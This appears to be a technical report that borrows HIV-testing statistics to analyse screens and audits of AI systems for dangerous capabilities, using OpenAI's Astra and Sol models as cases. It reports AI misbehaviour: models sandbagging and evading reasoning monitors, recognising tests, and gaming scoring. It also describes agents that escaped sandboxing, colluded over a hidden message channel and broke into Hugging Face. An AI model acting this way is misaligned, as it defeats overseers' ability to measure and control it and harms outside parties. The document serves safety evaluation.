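| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished procedures) | 156 | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 48.4% | 63.5% |

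These cut-offs are clear and defensible, but they compare a model with experts, while the threshold is about how much a model helps a novice. A model might help a novice a great deal before it outscores four out of five experts. The average expert scored 22.1% on the virology test, and a cut-off at that level would have flagged models earlier.

The cut-off and the scores are also imprecise. With 12 scientists, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-highest score, so replacing one or two people could move the cut-off noticeably. Astra's adjusted score on ProtocolQA is nearly nine points below the cut-off, but with 108 questions the margin of error is about nine points either way, so the result is weak evidence that Astra lacks the skill.

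A lower cut-off catches more dangerous models and sends more harmless ones to audit. The following illustration assumes that 100 models take a screen and 20 of them are dangerous. It also assumes that the dangerous models score 60 on average and the harmless ones 40, and that each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

| Cut-off | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models sent to audit | Total audits |
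|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 50 | 3 | 13 | 30 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 40 | 60 |

Lowering the cut-off from 60 to 50 takes about 2.6 extra audits for each extra dangerous model found, and lowering it again to 40 takes about 11. A lower cut-off is worthwhile if the harm from one missed model exceeds the cost of the audits needed to find it. For harms as severe as those in OpenAI's framework, 11 audits would be well worth doing if the developer could find enough experts to do them.

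OpenAI has acted on a low cut-off at least once. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already tightening security around Astra when its first judgement was only that it could not rule out the Critical level. That condition is much easier to meet than a finding that the model has reached the level.

A developer with several screens also needs a rule for combining their results. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution because it scored above the cut-off on three of four tests, though OpenAI noted that laboratory studies might change that conclusion. It found Astra to be below Critical because the model didn't reach the cut-off on any of the four tests for that level. The decision is harder when only one or two tests are positive. If each of four tests has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and their errors are independent,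 then auditing after any positive result catches 99.8% of dangerous models but also flags 34% of harmless ones. Requiring two positives catches 97% and flags 5%. Real tests of similar skills tend to make the same mistakes, so combining them helps less than in this example.

### Allowing for weak elicitation

A score measures what a model did in the test, which may be well short of what it can do, as Astra's result on the tacit-knowledge test shows. The percentages work out at 38 right answers out of 60, with another 16 questions that the model refused or deliberately answered only in part. The raw score of 63% is below the cut-off of 80%, but the score rises to 90% if those 16 questions count as correct, or 86% if they are left out. A screen that used only the raw score would have passed Astra, even though either correction puts it above the cut-off.

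Refusals can also change while the underlying ability stays the same. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, describes testing several variants of one model. An early variant with some safeguards switched off rarely refused requests on one sensitive task. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Anyone who scored refusals as failures would have concluded that the model had lost the ability within days.

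OpenAI's framework therefore calls for a test version that almost never refuses, with the most capable settings and the best available supporting software. If the company plans to release a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, testers should also try further training, because outsiders could do the same. All this costs time and money, which a cheap screen is supposed to save. A developer can skip some of it if the cut-off is low enough to make up the difference:

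cut-off for the cheap screen = cut-off under full elicitation − the most that full elicitation could add

On the tacit-knowledge test, refusals alone lowered scores by up to 27 points, so a screen that didn't correct for them would need a cut-off of about 53% instead of 80%. This gap changes from one model to the next. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, so a margin based on those models could have been too small. A developer has to measure the gap again whenever it changes how it trains models to refuse, and if it can't set an upper limit on the gap, it has no basis for using weak elicitation.

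A margin also fails when a test gives no credit for partial success. In one of OpenAI's expert-led assessments, Astra had to break into a web browser without human help. It could split the work among up to 64 copies of itself, and it first succeeded after 29 hours. A cheap version of that test with a two-hour limit might have recorded a score of zero, which no lower cut-off would have flagged. Tests that score intermediate steps are better suited to screening. ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks, awards up to 16 points for progress on each flaw. ExploitGym, a larger test of the same kind, counts only complete attacks, so a model could score zero until it is already dangerous. A screen could also use easier versions of the audit's tasks, which a model should pass some time before it can manage the full ones.

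### Trying the screen on known cases

Researchers can find out what a screen misses by running it on models that a stronger test has already classified. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity and Astra as Critical, so Sol is a known negative for the Critical threshold and Astra is a known positive. OpenAI ran the first two tests below, and the security company Irregular ran the others.

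| Test | What the model does | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench | Breaks out of restricted software | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench | Works out how programs function without their source code (four attempts) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| FrontierCyber | Finds and exploits flaws in real products | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Carries out long attacks (average success rate) | 27% | 59% |

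Every test ranks the two models correctly, but many tests of programming skill would too, because Astra is the stronger model in general. Two models are also too few to place the cut-off precisely, since any value between 5% and 45% on Sandbox Bench would sort them correctly.

The comparison is also partly circular. OpenAI explained when it announced the Critical rating that the judgement combined automated benchmarks with expert assessments, and a screen will naturally agree with a verdict it helped to produce. For a fair measurement, the experts would have to reach their conclusion without seeing the screen's scores.

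Even with a fair comparison, a small number of cases leaves a lot of room for misses. If a screen's true sensitivity is S, it has a chance of Sⁿ of detecting all of n independent known positives. The lowest sensitivity that is still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which that chance is 5%:

lowest plausible sensitivity = 0.05^(1/n)

| Known positives, all detected | Sensitivity is at least |
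|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 6 | 61% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 60 | 95% |
| 300 | 99% |

A single miss among 20 known positives lowers the bound on sensitivity from 86% to 78%, and a screen with one miss needs 93 known positives to demonstrate 95%. HIV researchers can recruit hundreds of infected people to test a kit, but for the Critical cybersecurity threshold, OpenAI has publicly named three models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. A screen that flagged all three would have a proven sensitivity of only 37%, and even that is too high because the formula assumes independent cases. Closely related models tend to have the same strengths and behave similarly in tests, so 60 saved versions of one model would not count as 60 cases.

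OpenAI has no known positives for the Critical level in biology. It based its preliminary cut-offs mainly on internal discussion and expert opinion, including a survey of 14 outside experts for three of the four tests, and it says they were difficult to set. Astra came closest to the cut-off on a test about a virus used to deliver genes, where it scored 0.53 against a cut-off of 0.60. Nobody yet knows whether a dangerous model would score 0.60 or 0.50.

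The way models are chosen for audit can also hide the screen's misses. The Safety Advisory Group orders a deep dive when it wants more evidence, which is more likely after a high score than a low one. If experts examine only the models the screen flags, they will find its false positives but none of its misses, so its sensitivity will appear to be 100%. Epidemiologists call this verification bias. Avoiding it requires auditing some models that pass, preferably chosen at random.

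Dangerous models are scarce, so researchers can test a screen by planting flaws. They train or instruct a model to misbehave in a particular way, then check whether the screen detects it. Because they planted the flaw, they know the correct result, and they can include unaltered models to count false alarms. OpenAI did something similar with the monitors that read Astra's written reasoning for signs of trouble. When told to evade them, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests (sandbagging) without detection, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. So the monitors' sensitivity to those planted faults was well below 100%. It may be higher for faults that arise naturally, since a model that hasn't been told to hide might not try to.

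Real incidents can supply test cases too. One of OpenAI's evaluations of research skill includes six tasks in which an AI model, acting as the auditor, has to rediscover misbehaviour or faulty training environments that OpenAI had found in its own experiments. The model gets no hint about what to look for. These cases are more realistic than planted ones, but even a perfect score on all six would show only that the auditor's sensitivity is at least 61%.

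After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also built traps from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs, so the traps can catch a model that behaves this way. At that rate, five independent runs would all miss the behaviour less than 2% of the time. Astra never tried, which is a real difference between the models, but it may also have been better at recognising a test. OpenAI cautions that the absence of failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

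### Screens that every model trips

A screen that worked last year may no longer distinguish between models. OpenAI thinks two of the three High biology tests that Astra tripped may be saturated, meaning models already score too high for the results to be informative, and it is considering retiring them. For the same reason, it has already dropped both of its automated tests for the High cybersecurity threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. SRE-Bench first appeared in OpenAI's safety reports in September 2026, and Astra's score of 99.2% left almost no room for a later model to do better.

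A screen can return a run of positives for two reasons. The first is that every new model really is above the threshold. The screen is then still accurate, but its result no longer changes any decision, so the developer can apply the safeguards to all its leading models and spend the testing effort on the next threshold up. OpenAI has largely done this in biology, where it keeps the High safeguards in place and has introduced three new tests for the Critical level. The second reason is that the test has become easy for harmless models too, so its specificity has collapsed. The developer has to audit some of the flagged models to find out which reason applies, because the scores alone can't show it.

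A test can become too easy when its answers leak. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the 2023 flaw described to it, then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used it to break in. OpenAI suspected that past exposure to such flaws had inflated the scores, so it built a replacement test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol on these and also found two previously unknown flaws, which is good evidence that memory didn't explain the whole result.

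Replacing a screen's test material keeps it useful for longer, but the sensitivity measured on the old version doesn't carry over to the new one, so the developer has to run the new version on the known positives again. This is a good reason to keep older models available for testing and to use both versions side by side for a while. When OpenAI retired two biology tests, it reported their results one last time.

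The opposite problem is a test that every model fails. On one of those retired tests, which asked models to pick out the protein that binds to a target, Sol scored 7.6% and Astra 0%, against a cut-off of 30%. Scores so close to zero give little indication of how far a model is from being dangerous. The name of a software setting also revealed that each set of five proteins contained exactly one right answer, and some interim versions of the model noticed. OpenAI found this by reading transcripts, which any developer can do with little effort before trusting a score.

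### When the audit is wrong too

All these measurements depend on the audit's verdict being correct, but no AI audit is as dependable as the virus test that HIV researchers use. Two strong assessments of Astra got noticeably different results. OpenAI's experts watched it build working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular found serious new flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Both reports can be accurate, because the targets and the effort differed. But the Critical threshold refers specifically to hardened systems, so a developer with only Irregular's results would have had a weaker case for that rating.

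Audits can also overstate a model's abilities. The browser that Astra broke into after 29 hours lacked some of the protections in the public version. OpenAI's experts noticed this afterwards and had the model attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. If they hadn't checked, they would have counted a break-in to a weaker browser than the one they meant to test.

An imperfect audit can make a screen look better than it is. Suppose that 100 models are dangerous and the audit identifies 80 of them. The screen flags 72 of those 80, so its measured sensitivity is 90%. If it flags only 4 of the 20 that the audit missed, its true sensitivity is 76%, and researchers will wrongly record those 4 as false positives. The two figures would agree if the screen and the audit made unrelated mistakes, but that is unlikely because a model that refuses questions or recognises a test can distort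 the results of both. Discussing OpenAI's latest biology results in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that the models have reached the Critical level but isn't confident that they haven't, partly because the models often seem to know when they are being tested.

Researchers can reduce the problem in several ways. They can count a model as dangerous if any one of several strong assessments indicates that it is, which reduces misses but adds some false positives. They can correct a model's status when better elicitation or an incident reveals an ability that the audit missed. They can also use planted flaws, which are known without an audit, though this only covers the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to plant.

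Basing a test's answers on experiments also helps. OpenAI retired a test of DNA design partly because another AI model scored it, so a high mark might only have meant that Astra had learned to copy that model's mistakes. The new biology tests use laboratory measurements, most of them unpublished. This makes each answer more trustworthy but doesn't show what overall score would be dangerous.

Two audit teams working separately can estimate how many behaviours both have missed, using a method that ecologists developed to count animals. Suppose one team finds 20 dangerous behaviours in a model and the other finds 16, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If its 16 are also 60% of all the dangerous behaviours, the total is about 27. The teams have found 24 between them, so about three remain. This too assumes that the teams' misses are unrelated. If the same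 behaviours are hard for both to find, more than three remain, so the estimate is best read as a minimum.

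## Estimating how long a dangerous capability can go undetected

When a screen misses a dangerous model, the harm depends partly on how long the model goes undetected. Results from the Seattle HIV model weighed against replacing laboratory tests with home tests, mainly because the home test can miss infections up to three months old. Anyone who wants to replace an audit with a screen needs to estimate the equivalent period for AI.

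The delay before a test can detect HIV is biological, and researchers can measure it by testing the same people repeatedly after infection. Four delays can keep a dangerous AI ability hidden, and each has its own remedy.

| Why nobody has noticed the ability | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The screen can't show it yet | The cut-off is well above the level at which the ability becomes dangerous | Lower cut-off, better elicitation |
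| The next test is not due | A model crosses the threshold during training, a week after its last test | More frequent tests |
| Staff are using the model before anyone has tested it | The developer tests only before public release | Tests before internal use |
| The ability rose after the test | Somebody connects the model to new tools or finds better prompts | New tests after each change |

A cut-off that is too high is the closest match to the HIV window, but time alone doesn't end the delay it causes. An infected person who tests negative today will probably test positive in a few weeks, because antibodies keep building up. A finished AI model's weights stay the same, so the same screen will give much the same score next year. The screen turns positive only when the developer trains a more capable successor, or when somebody finds a better way to use the existing model.

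### How far past the threshold a model can get

In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) mathematically model how long a dangerous capability can go undetected. They place danger on a single scale and order tests by the level each can detect. A test can show that an AI model has reached a certain level but cannot rule out a higher one, so they estimate the AI model's danger as the highest level any test has detected.

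The model's main quantity is the test sensitivity rate, r, which describes how well the tests cover each stretch of the scale and is different from a test's sensitivity. If r is 2 per unit of progress, the tests covering one hundredth of a unit have about a 2% chance of catching an AI model that has passed that stretch.

Suppose that an AI model is a distance d past the threshold, and divide that distance into n small steps. The tests for each step have a chance of about r × d ÷ n of catching the model, so the chance that all of them miss is (1 − r × d ÷ n)ⁿ. As the steps get smaller, this approaches exp(−r × d), so:

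chance of having noticed the crossing = 1 − exp(−r × d)

| Distance past the threshold | Noticed if r = 2 | Noticed if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 units | 63% | 22% |
| 1 unit | 86% | 39% |
| 2 units | 98% | 63% |
| 5 units | over 99.9% | 92% |

The mean lag comes from adding up, over every distance, the chance that the crossing is still unnoticed:

mean lag = ∫ exp(−r × d) dd, from 0 to infinity = 1 ÷ r

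When r is 2, the AI model gets an average of half a unit past the threshold before anyone notices, and when r is 0.5, it gets two units past. Individual lags vary widely. Half of all crossings are noticed within 0.69 ÷ r, but one in twenty is still unnoticed at 3 ÷ r, three times the mean.

In Bova and colleagues' example, danger is measured from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and danger rises by one unit per time step. The mean lag is 0.5 steps with thorough testing and 1.5 steps when r is a quarter as high. Those lags fit r values of 2 and 0.5. The second lag is 1.5 rather than 2 because the scale ends at 10 and the average leaves out the 8% of crossings still undetected when danger reaches that level.

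Leaving missed crossings out of the average lag can make bad testing look good. In another version of the example, testing almost stops at level 6, one unit past the threshold, where r drops to 0.1. The weaker set of tests misses 40% of crossings, yet the mean lag among those it detects falls from 1.5 to 1.27. A developer should therefore ask what share of crossings its tests would miss before asking about the average lag.

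In the same example, both sets of tests miss more than 80% of crossings if the threshold lies beyond the point where good testing stops, so a developer needs tests for levels well above the threshold. But if all the effort goes into the highest levels, nobody would see the danger approaching. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current level and tests for more severe dangers.

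The model assumes a single scale of danger, which is hard to reconcile with Astra's mixed results on OpenAI's tests for the High biology threshold. Bova and colleagues also assume that there are no false positives, to keep the mathematics tractable. In practice, one false alarm at a high level is enough to raise an estimate based on the highest level that any test detects.

The formula also assumes that each test misses independently of the others. If one dangerous model in five recognised every test and hid its ability in all of them, the chance of detecting a dangerous model would level off at 80%, however far past the threshold the models went. Bova and colleagues list strategic underperformance among the reasons r may fall at higher levels of danger.

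Nobody has measured r for a real set of AI tests. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, and concluded that the results could not be converted to a rate. The model is more useful for comparing two testing plans than for predicting a particular lag.

### From units of progress to months

A developer needs a way to convert a lag in units of progress into months, and the best available conversion uses METR's time horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR measured them on 228 software tasks. The length of a task is the time it takes a human, regardless of how long the AI takes. To measure it, METR had software engineers attempt each task, typically about four times, and averaged the times of the successful attempts. For the 29% of tasks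 without a valid measurement, it used an expert's estimate. AI models then tried the same tasks repeatedly, and a curve was fitted to show how each model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve passes 50%. GPT-4's was about 4 minutes.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at one time horizon, and that the screen fires only at some multiple of it. The delay is then the number of doublings between the two, multiplied by the doubling time:

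delay in months = 3.6 × log₂(level at which the screen fires ÷ dangerous level)

METR originally estimated a doubling about every 7 months for 2019 to 2025. The last column shows how much the answer depends on the doubling time.

| The screen fires at | Delay if horizons double every 3.6 months | Delay if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the dangerous level | 2.1 months | 4.1 months |
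| 2 times | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| 4 times | 7.2 months | 14 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 23 months |

If a model became dangerous once it could do a week's work, but the screen flagged only models that could do four weeks' work, the developer's models would pass the screen for about seven months after they had become dangerous. Faster progress would shorten this window without making it safer, because the models would still reach four times the dangerous level by the end of it, and the developer would have had less time to prepare.

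The same conversion works for Bova's model if one unit of progress is one doubling. The mean lag is then 3.6 ÷ r months, or 1.8 months for the thorough tests and 7.2 months for the weaker ones.

These figures are rough, but the doubling time is fairly robust. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. That would change the seven-month delay by less than a month. The horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could plausibly shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to 4.3 months of progress. Converting the gap between two levels into months is therefore safer than dating when a model crossed one of them.

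The data are weakest for long tasks, which matter most for today's models. METR (2026) reported in January that it had measured how long humans take on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. It also found that the trend depended somewhat on which tasks it included. The November update added longer tasks, on which public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours.

A tenfold increase in task length also does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The formula converts both increases into 12 months. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length, and the leading models are now well past that range. But a new set of longer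 tasks could also include a range where difficulty barely rises with length.

A larger problem is that time horizons mostly measure software work that a program can check, while the dangerous capability may be something else. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes much weaker results on tasks that need judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful.

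Horizons may also be shorter and grow more slowly in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. This is one commentator's calculation, and it compares very different kinds of task. But if a dangerous ability depends on messy, open-ended work, a fourfold gap could take much longer than seven months to close.

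Finally, the trend is an average over many releases, but a single developer's models improve in jumps. A jump like the one from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra on the AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range can take a developer's models from below the dangerous level to above the screen's cut-off in one step, leaving no window in which the screen misses a dangerous model. A smaller jump could leave a dangerous model just below the cut-off, where the screen would miss it for as long as people use it.

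A developer has to re-estimate how long a dangerous capability can go undetected whenever the screen, the way it is used, or the rate of AI progress changes. By contrast, the window period measured for an HIV test applies to new patients to within a few weeks.

### When the harm comes before the release test

Both calculations assume that the developer runs its tests in time. In July 2026, OpenAI was still testing its models on ExploitGym, a hacking test, with some safeguards switched off, when the models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had tried to isolate the models from the internet.

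OpenAI's technical report on the incident attributes most of the activity to a research prototype about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in groups. Only a few staff used the prototype, and OpenAI never intended to release it, so a rule requiring a test only before release would never have required testing it.

The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, separate copies of the models working on their own tasks, had discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the automated scoring. Together they reached milestones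 that no agent could have reached alone, so testing one agent at a time would have underestimated what they could do.

There had been signs of trouble for two months.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 May | In a training run, an agent with an impossible task tries to get internet access and fails |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and an internal team notices some of this activity |
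| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the evaluation can continue |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of a shared internal service, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by a new route |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a breach |
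| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were involved |

The first attempt to reach the internet came nine weeks before the break-in, and OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it with its own models. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access on several groups of machines. That is far faster than any testing schedule, so only continuous monitoring could have caught it in time.

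The delay was in noticing what the agents were doing and acting on it. No screen had wrongly cleared a model, since OpenAI already rated Sol as High in cybersecurity and the tests were meant to find out what the models could do. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted the alert of 27 June, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. OpenAI also concluded that the system-level guardrails on its products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. If so, the models had weaker safeguards during testing than they would have had after release.

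Barnett and Thiergart (2024) had already warned in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests after training may come too late for a model that acts against its developer's wishes, because it could already have done the damage during training or internal use. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, made the same point after the breach, when Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quoted him as saying that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm". An HIV test carries no comparable risk, since taking a sample doesn't expose anybody else to the virus.

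### When to test

A developer can start during training, by running a screen on checkpoints, the copies of a model that it saves along the way. The aim is to see a weaker form of the ability before the dangerous form arrives. Barnett and Thiergart call the distance between the two a safety buffer, and it limits how far apart the tests can be:

longest safe gap between tests = warning time − time needed to put safeguards in place

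Suppose a screen fires at half the dangerous level and the safeguards take two months. At METR's current rate, the screen gives 3.6 months of warning, so the developer has to test at least every 1.6 months. If the screen fires at a quarter of the dangerous level, tests can be up to 5.2 months apart.

Those limits assume steady progress, but a single training run may produce several months of average progress in a few weeks. Scheduling tests by computing power used, or by the rise in general test scores, is therefore safer than scheduling them by the calendar. Barnett and Thiergart also describe a case that no schedule can fix, in which the weaker and the dangerous forms of an ability appear at the same time, perhaps because one improvement produced both.

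More frequent tests don't help much if the cut-off is too high. Moving from monthly to weekly tests shortens the average wait for the next test by about a week and a half. If the screen flags a model only at twice the dangerous level, that reduction is small compared with the 3.6-month delay caused by the cut-off. Men in the Seattle model had the same problem when they tested more often with a kit that had a three-month window.

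The Hugging Face breach is a strong argument for reviewing what agents do during training as well as scoring them. The prototype trained during the weeks when agents could use the unintended message board and reach the internet, so it may have learned some of its later behaviour there. A score on a set of hacking tasks would not have revealed that.

The next test should come before internal deployment, when staff or other AI systems first get broad access to the model. By then the developer needs to know what the model tends to do as well as what it can do. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate measures for three stages: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse after release.

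Early testing can give useful warning. OpenAI published its concern about Astra's cyber abilities on 7 August, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. The model was still unreleased then, and it was not rated Critical until a month later.

Pre-release tests should be the most thorough, but outside testers have little time for them. Some told Axios they now get days instead of weeks, and they often share a single connection to the model, which limits how many tests they can run. If the developer has already run cheap screening tests on earlier checkpoints, outside testers can spend those days on work that needs experts.

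Models still need testing after release, because new tools can suddenly change their abilities. In a 2024 example given by Barnett and Thiergart, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one type in a benchmark. With new scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. METR's doubling time can't predict such a jump, because the model itself did not change.

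Newer models may depend less on scaffolding, as Barnett and Thiergart tentatively expected, but the agents at Hugging Face gained a great deal just from being able to communicate with one another. A developer should therefore repeat the screen whenever it adds tools, lets more copies of a model work together or trains the model further. It can't see every change that outsiders make, so it should also retest released models at regular intervals with the best tools publicly available at the time.

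## Deciding which audits to replace and how often to screen

A developer can afford to screen a model after every change only if a screen costs much less than an audit. Few organisations publish either cost, but the available figures for the two are far apart.

### What screens and audits cost

The best-documented figure for audit costs comes from the six-day outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investigation used about $400,000 in API credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI supplied the credits free, and the investigators spent them on a model from the same family as the ones that took part in the attack. The figure gives only a rough idea of what an audit costs, because it excludes the researchers' time and because investigating a past incident is a different job from auditing what a model can do.

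OpenAI's own search of its records cost far more. The company had AI agents scan over 7 billion logs, and Fortune (2026) put the computing cost at about $4 million if OpenAI used older Nvidia chips and $15 million if it used newer ones. An outsider paying OpenAI's normal prices would have paid much more than these internal costs. An auditor who needs to search a developer's records on that scale must therefore either depend on the developer for computing power or search only a sample.

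Automated tests are much cheaper. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes 242 runs, each testing one AI agent on a whole benchmark, that cost $46,000 in total, or about $190 each. The cost of a run varied by a factor of about 10,000 across benchmarks, and some runs cost more than $1,000. Part of the difference comes from model prices. Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash for the same amount of input text. Frontier models are at the expensive end, but even 20 tests at $1,000 each would cost only $20,000, a twentieth of the credits used in the investigation. That excludes the cost of building the tests, which a developer has to pay again whenever a test becomes too easy or its answers leak.

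A shortage of people may limit audits more than a shortage of money, because experts take longer to find than funds. According to METR's *Updates*, METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, nearly 180 times the value of those credits. But Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that describes METR and similar groups as "woefully under-resourced" and struggling to run all the assessments that companies and governments ask for.

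Outside testers also need time with the model, and some told Axios that they get only days before a release. But in 2026, METR reported two three-week projects, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, that tested the systems the companies use to monitor their own AI agents. Neither project had to finish before a model's release, so long audits may fit better between releases than just before one.

Developers have begun to offer more lasting access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, although *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that these fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Evaluators who already know a company's systems should be able to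 start the next audit sooner. The supply of auditors may grow more slowly. A bill that California's legislature passed in August gives the state until January 2028 to certify independent organisations that can test frontier models.

### The break-even point for an AI developer

Screens cost so much less than audits that a developer could save money by replacing most of its audits with them. Whether it would find dangerous models as quickly depends on how many screens it runs and how fast it confirms the positives. The developer can estimate this roughly with the equation Viguerie and colleagues used for HIV self-tests, treating screens as the self-tests and audits as the laboratory tests.

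Suppose a developer audits its leading model every six months, and an audit detects 95% of dangerous models. The developer then replaces three quarters of its audits with a screen that detects 70%, and a positive screen takes a month to confirm. All these figures are invented, and the 95% is especially optimistic for some risks. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, so nobody can give an audit's sensitivity for that risk. The example works better for an ability such as hacking.

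Before the change, the detection rate is 0.95 ÷ 6, or 0.158 per month. Afterwards it is:

screens: 0.75 × 0.70 ÷ (6 + 1) = 0.075

audits: 0.25 × 0.95 ÷ 6 = 0.040

The total is 0.115, about 28% lower than before. To get back to the original rate, the developer has to test more often.

| Time to confirmation | Fall in detection rate without extra testing | Extra testing needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
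| None | 20% | 25% |
| 1 month | 28% | 44% |
| 2 months | 34% | 65% |
| 3 months | 38% | 87% |

With a one-month delay in confirmation, breaking even takes 2.9 tests a year instead of two. Audits make up a quarter of all tests in the table, so this means a screen every five and a half months and an audit every 17 months. A developer that audits once every two years would have to screen every 4.7 months if confirmation takes one month, and every 2.6 months if it takes three. If confirmation takes about six months or more, no amount of screening is enough, because the old audits would have found the model by then.

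Delay matters much more in this example than in the national HIV model. In that model, when three quarters of tests were self-tests, lengthening the delay from one month to three raised the extra testing needed from 11.4% to 13.6%. Here, the same change raises it from 44% to 87%, because each month of delay adds a sixth to the developer's six-month wait but little to the wait of a man who tests once in 85 months. If the developer had been auditing every three months, a one-month delay would require 65% extra testing.

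With a one-month delay in confirming positives, raising the screen's sensitivity from 70% to 90% also reduces the extra testing needed, from 44% to 19%. Eliminating the delay instead reduces it to 25%. A developer that already confirms positives within a month may therefore gain more from improving the screen than from confirming them faster.

The equation is an approximation that makes the screens look better than they are. It assumes that tests come at random times, so the average wait for the next one is as long as the whole interval. Real audits follow a schedule, so a model that crosses the threshold at a random moment waits only three months on average for the next six-monthly audit, and a one-month delay in confirmation is a third of that. If the tests are evenly spaced, keeping the average time to a confirmed detection the same takes about 47% more testing with immediate confirmation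 and 85% more with a one-month delay.

The equation also treats each test as an independent chance of detection. If the same 30% of dangerous models pass the screen every time, only an audit can find them. Replacing three quarters of the audits, with no extra testing, would lengthen the average time to find those models from about six months to 25 months, and extra screens would not shorten it. A developer should therefore screen after each change to a model or its tools, and treat the intervals calculated above as the maximum gap between screens.

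False alarms limit the savings because every positive screen needs an audit to confirm it. Suppose an audit costs $400,000 and a screen $20,000. Two audits a year cost $800,000, and the break-even mix for a one-month delay costs about $330,000. The difference would pay for 1.2 more audits. The developer runs about 2.2 screens a year, so it loses money if more than 54% of them come back positive. A screen that comes back positive for nearly every new model, like some of OpenAI's older biology tests, can't replace any audits.

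Running full assessments more often can mean rushing them, as Anthropic found. Its first policy required a round of evaluations every three months, and Anthropic (2026) reports that one round finished three days late because staff were improving their elicitation. Some evaluations also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping its best answer. In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Rushed audits that all leave out the same technique will keep missing the same models. The equation doesn't account for this, so it favors quarterly audits unless rushing halves their sensitivity. Anthropic's decision was reasonable, but it left a longer gap between audits for cheap screens to cover.

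### Rules on which models get a full assessment

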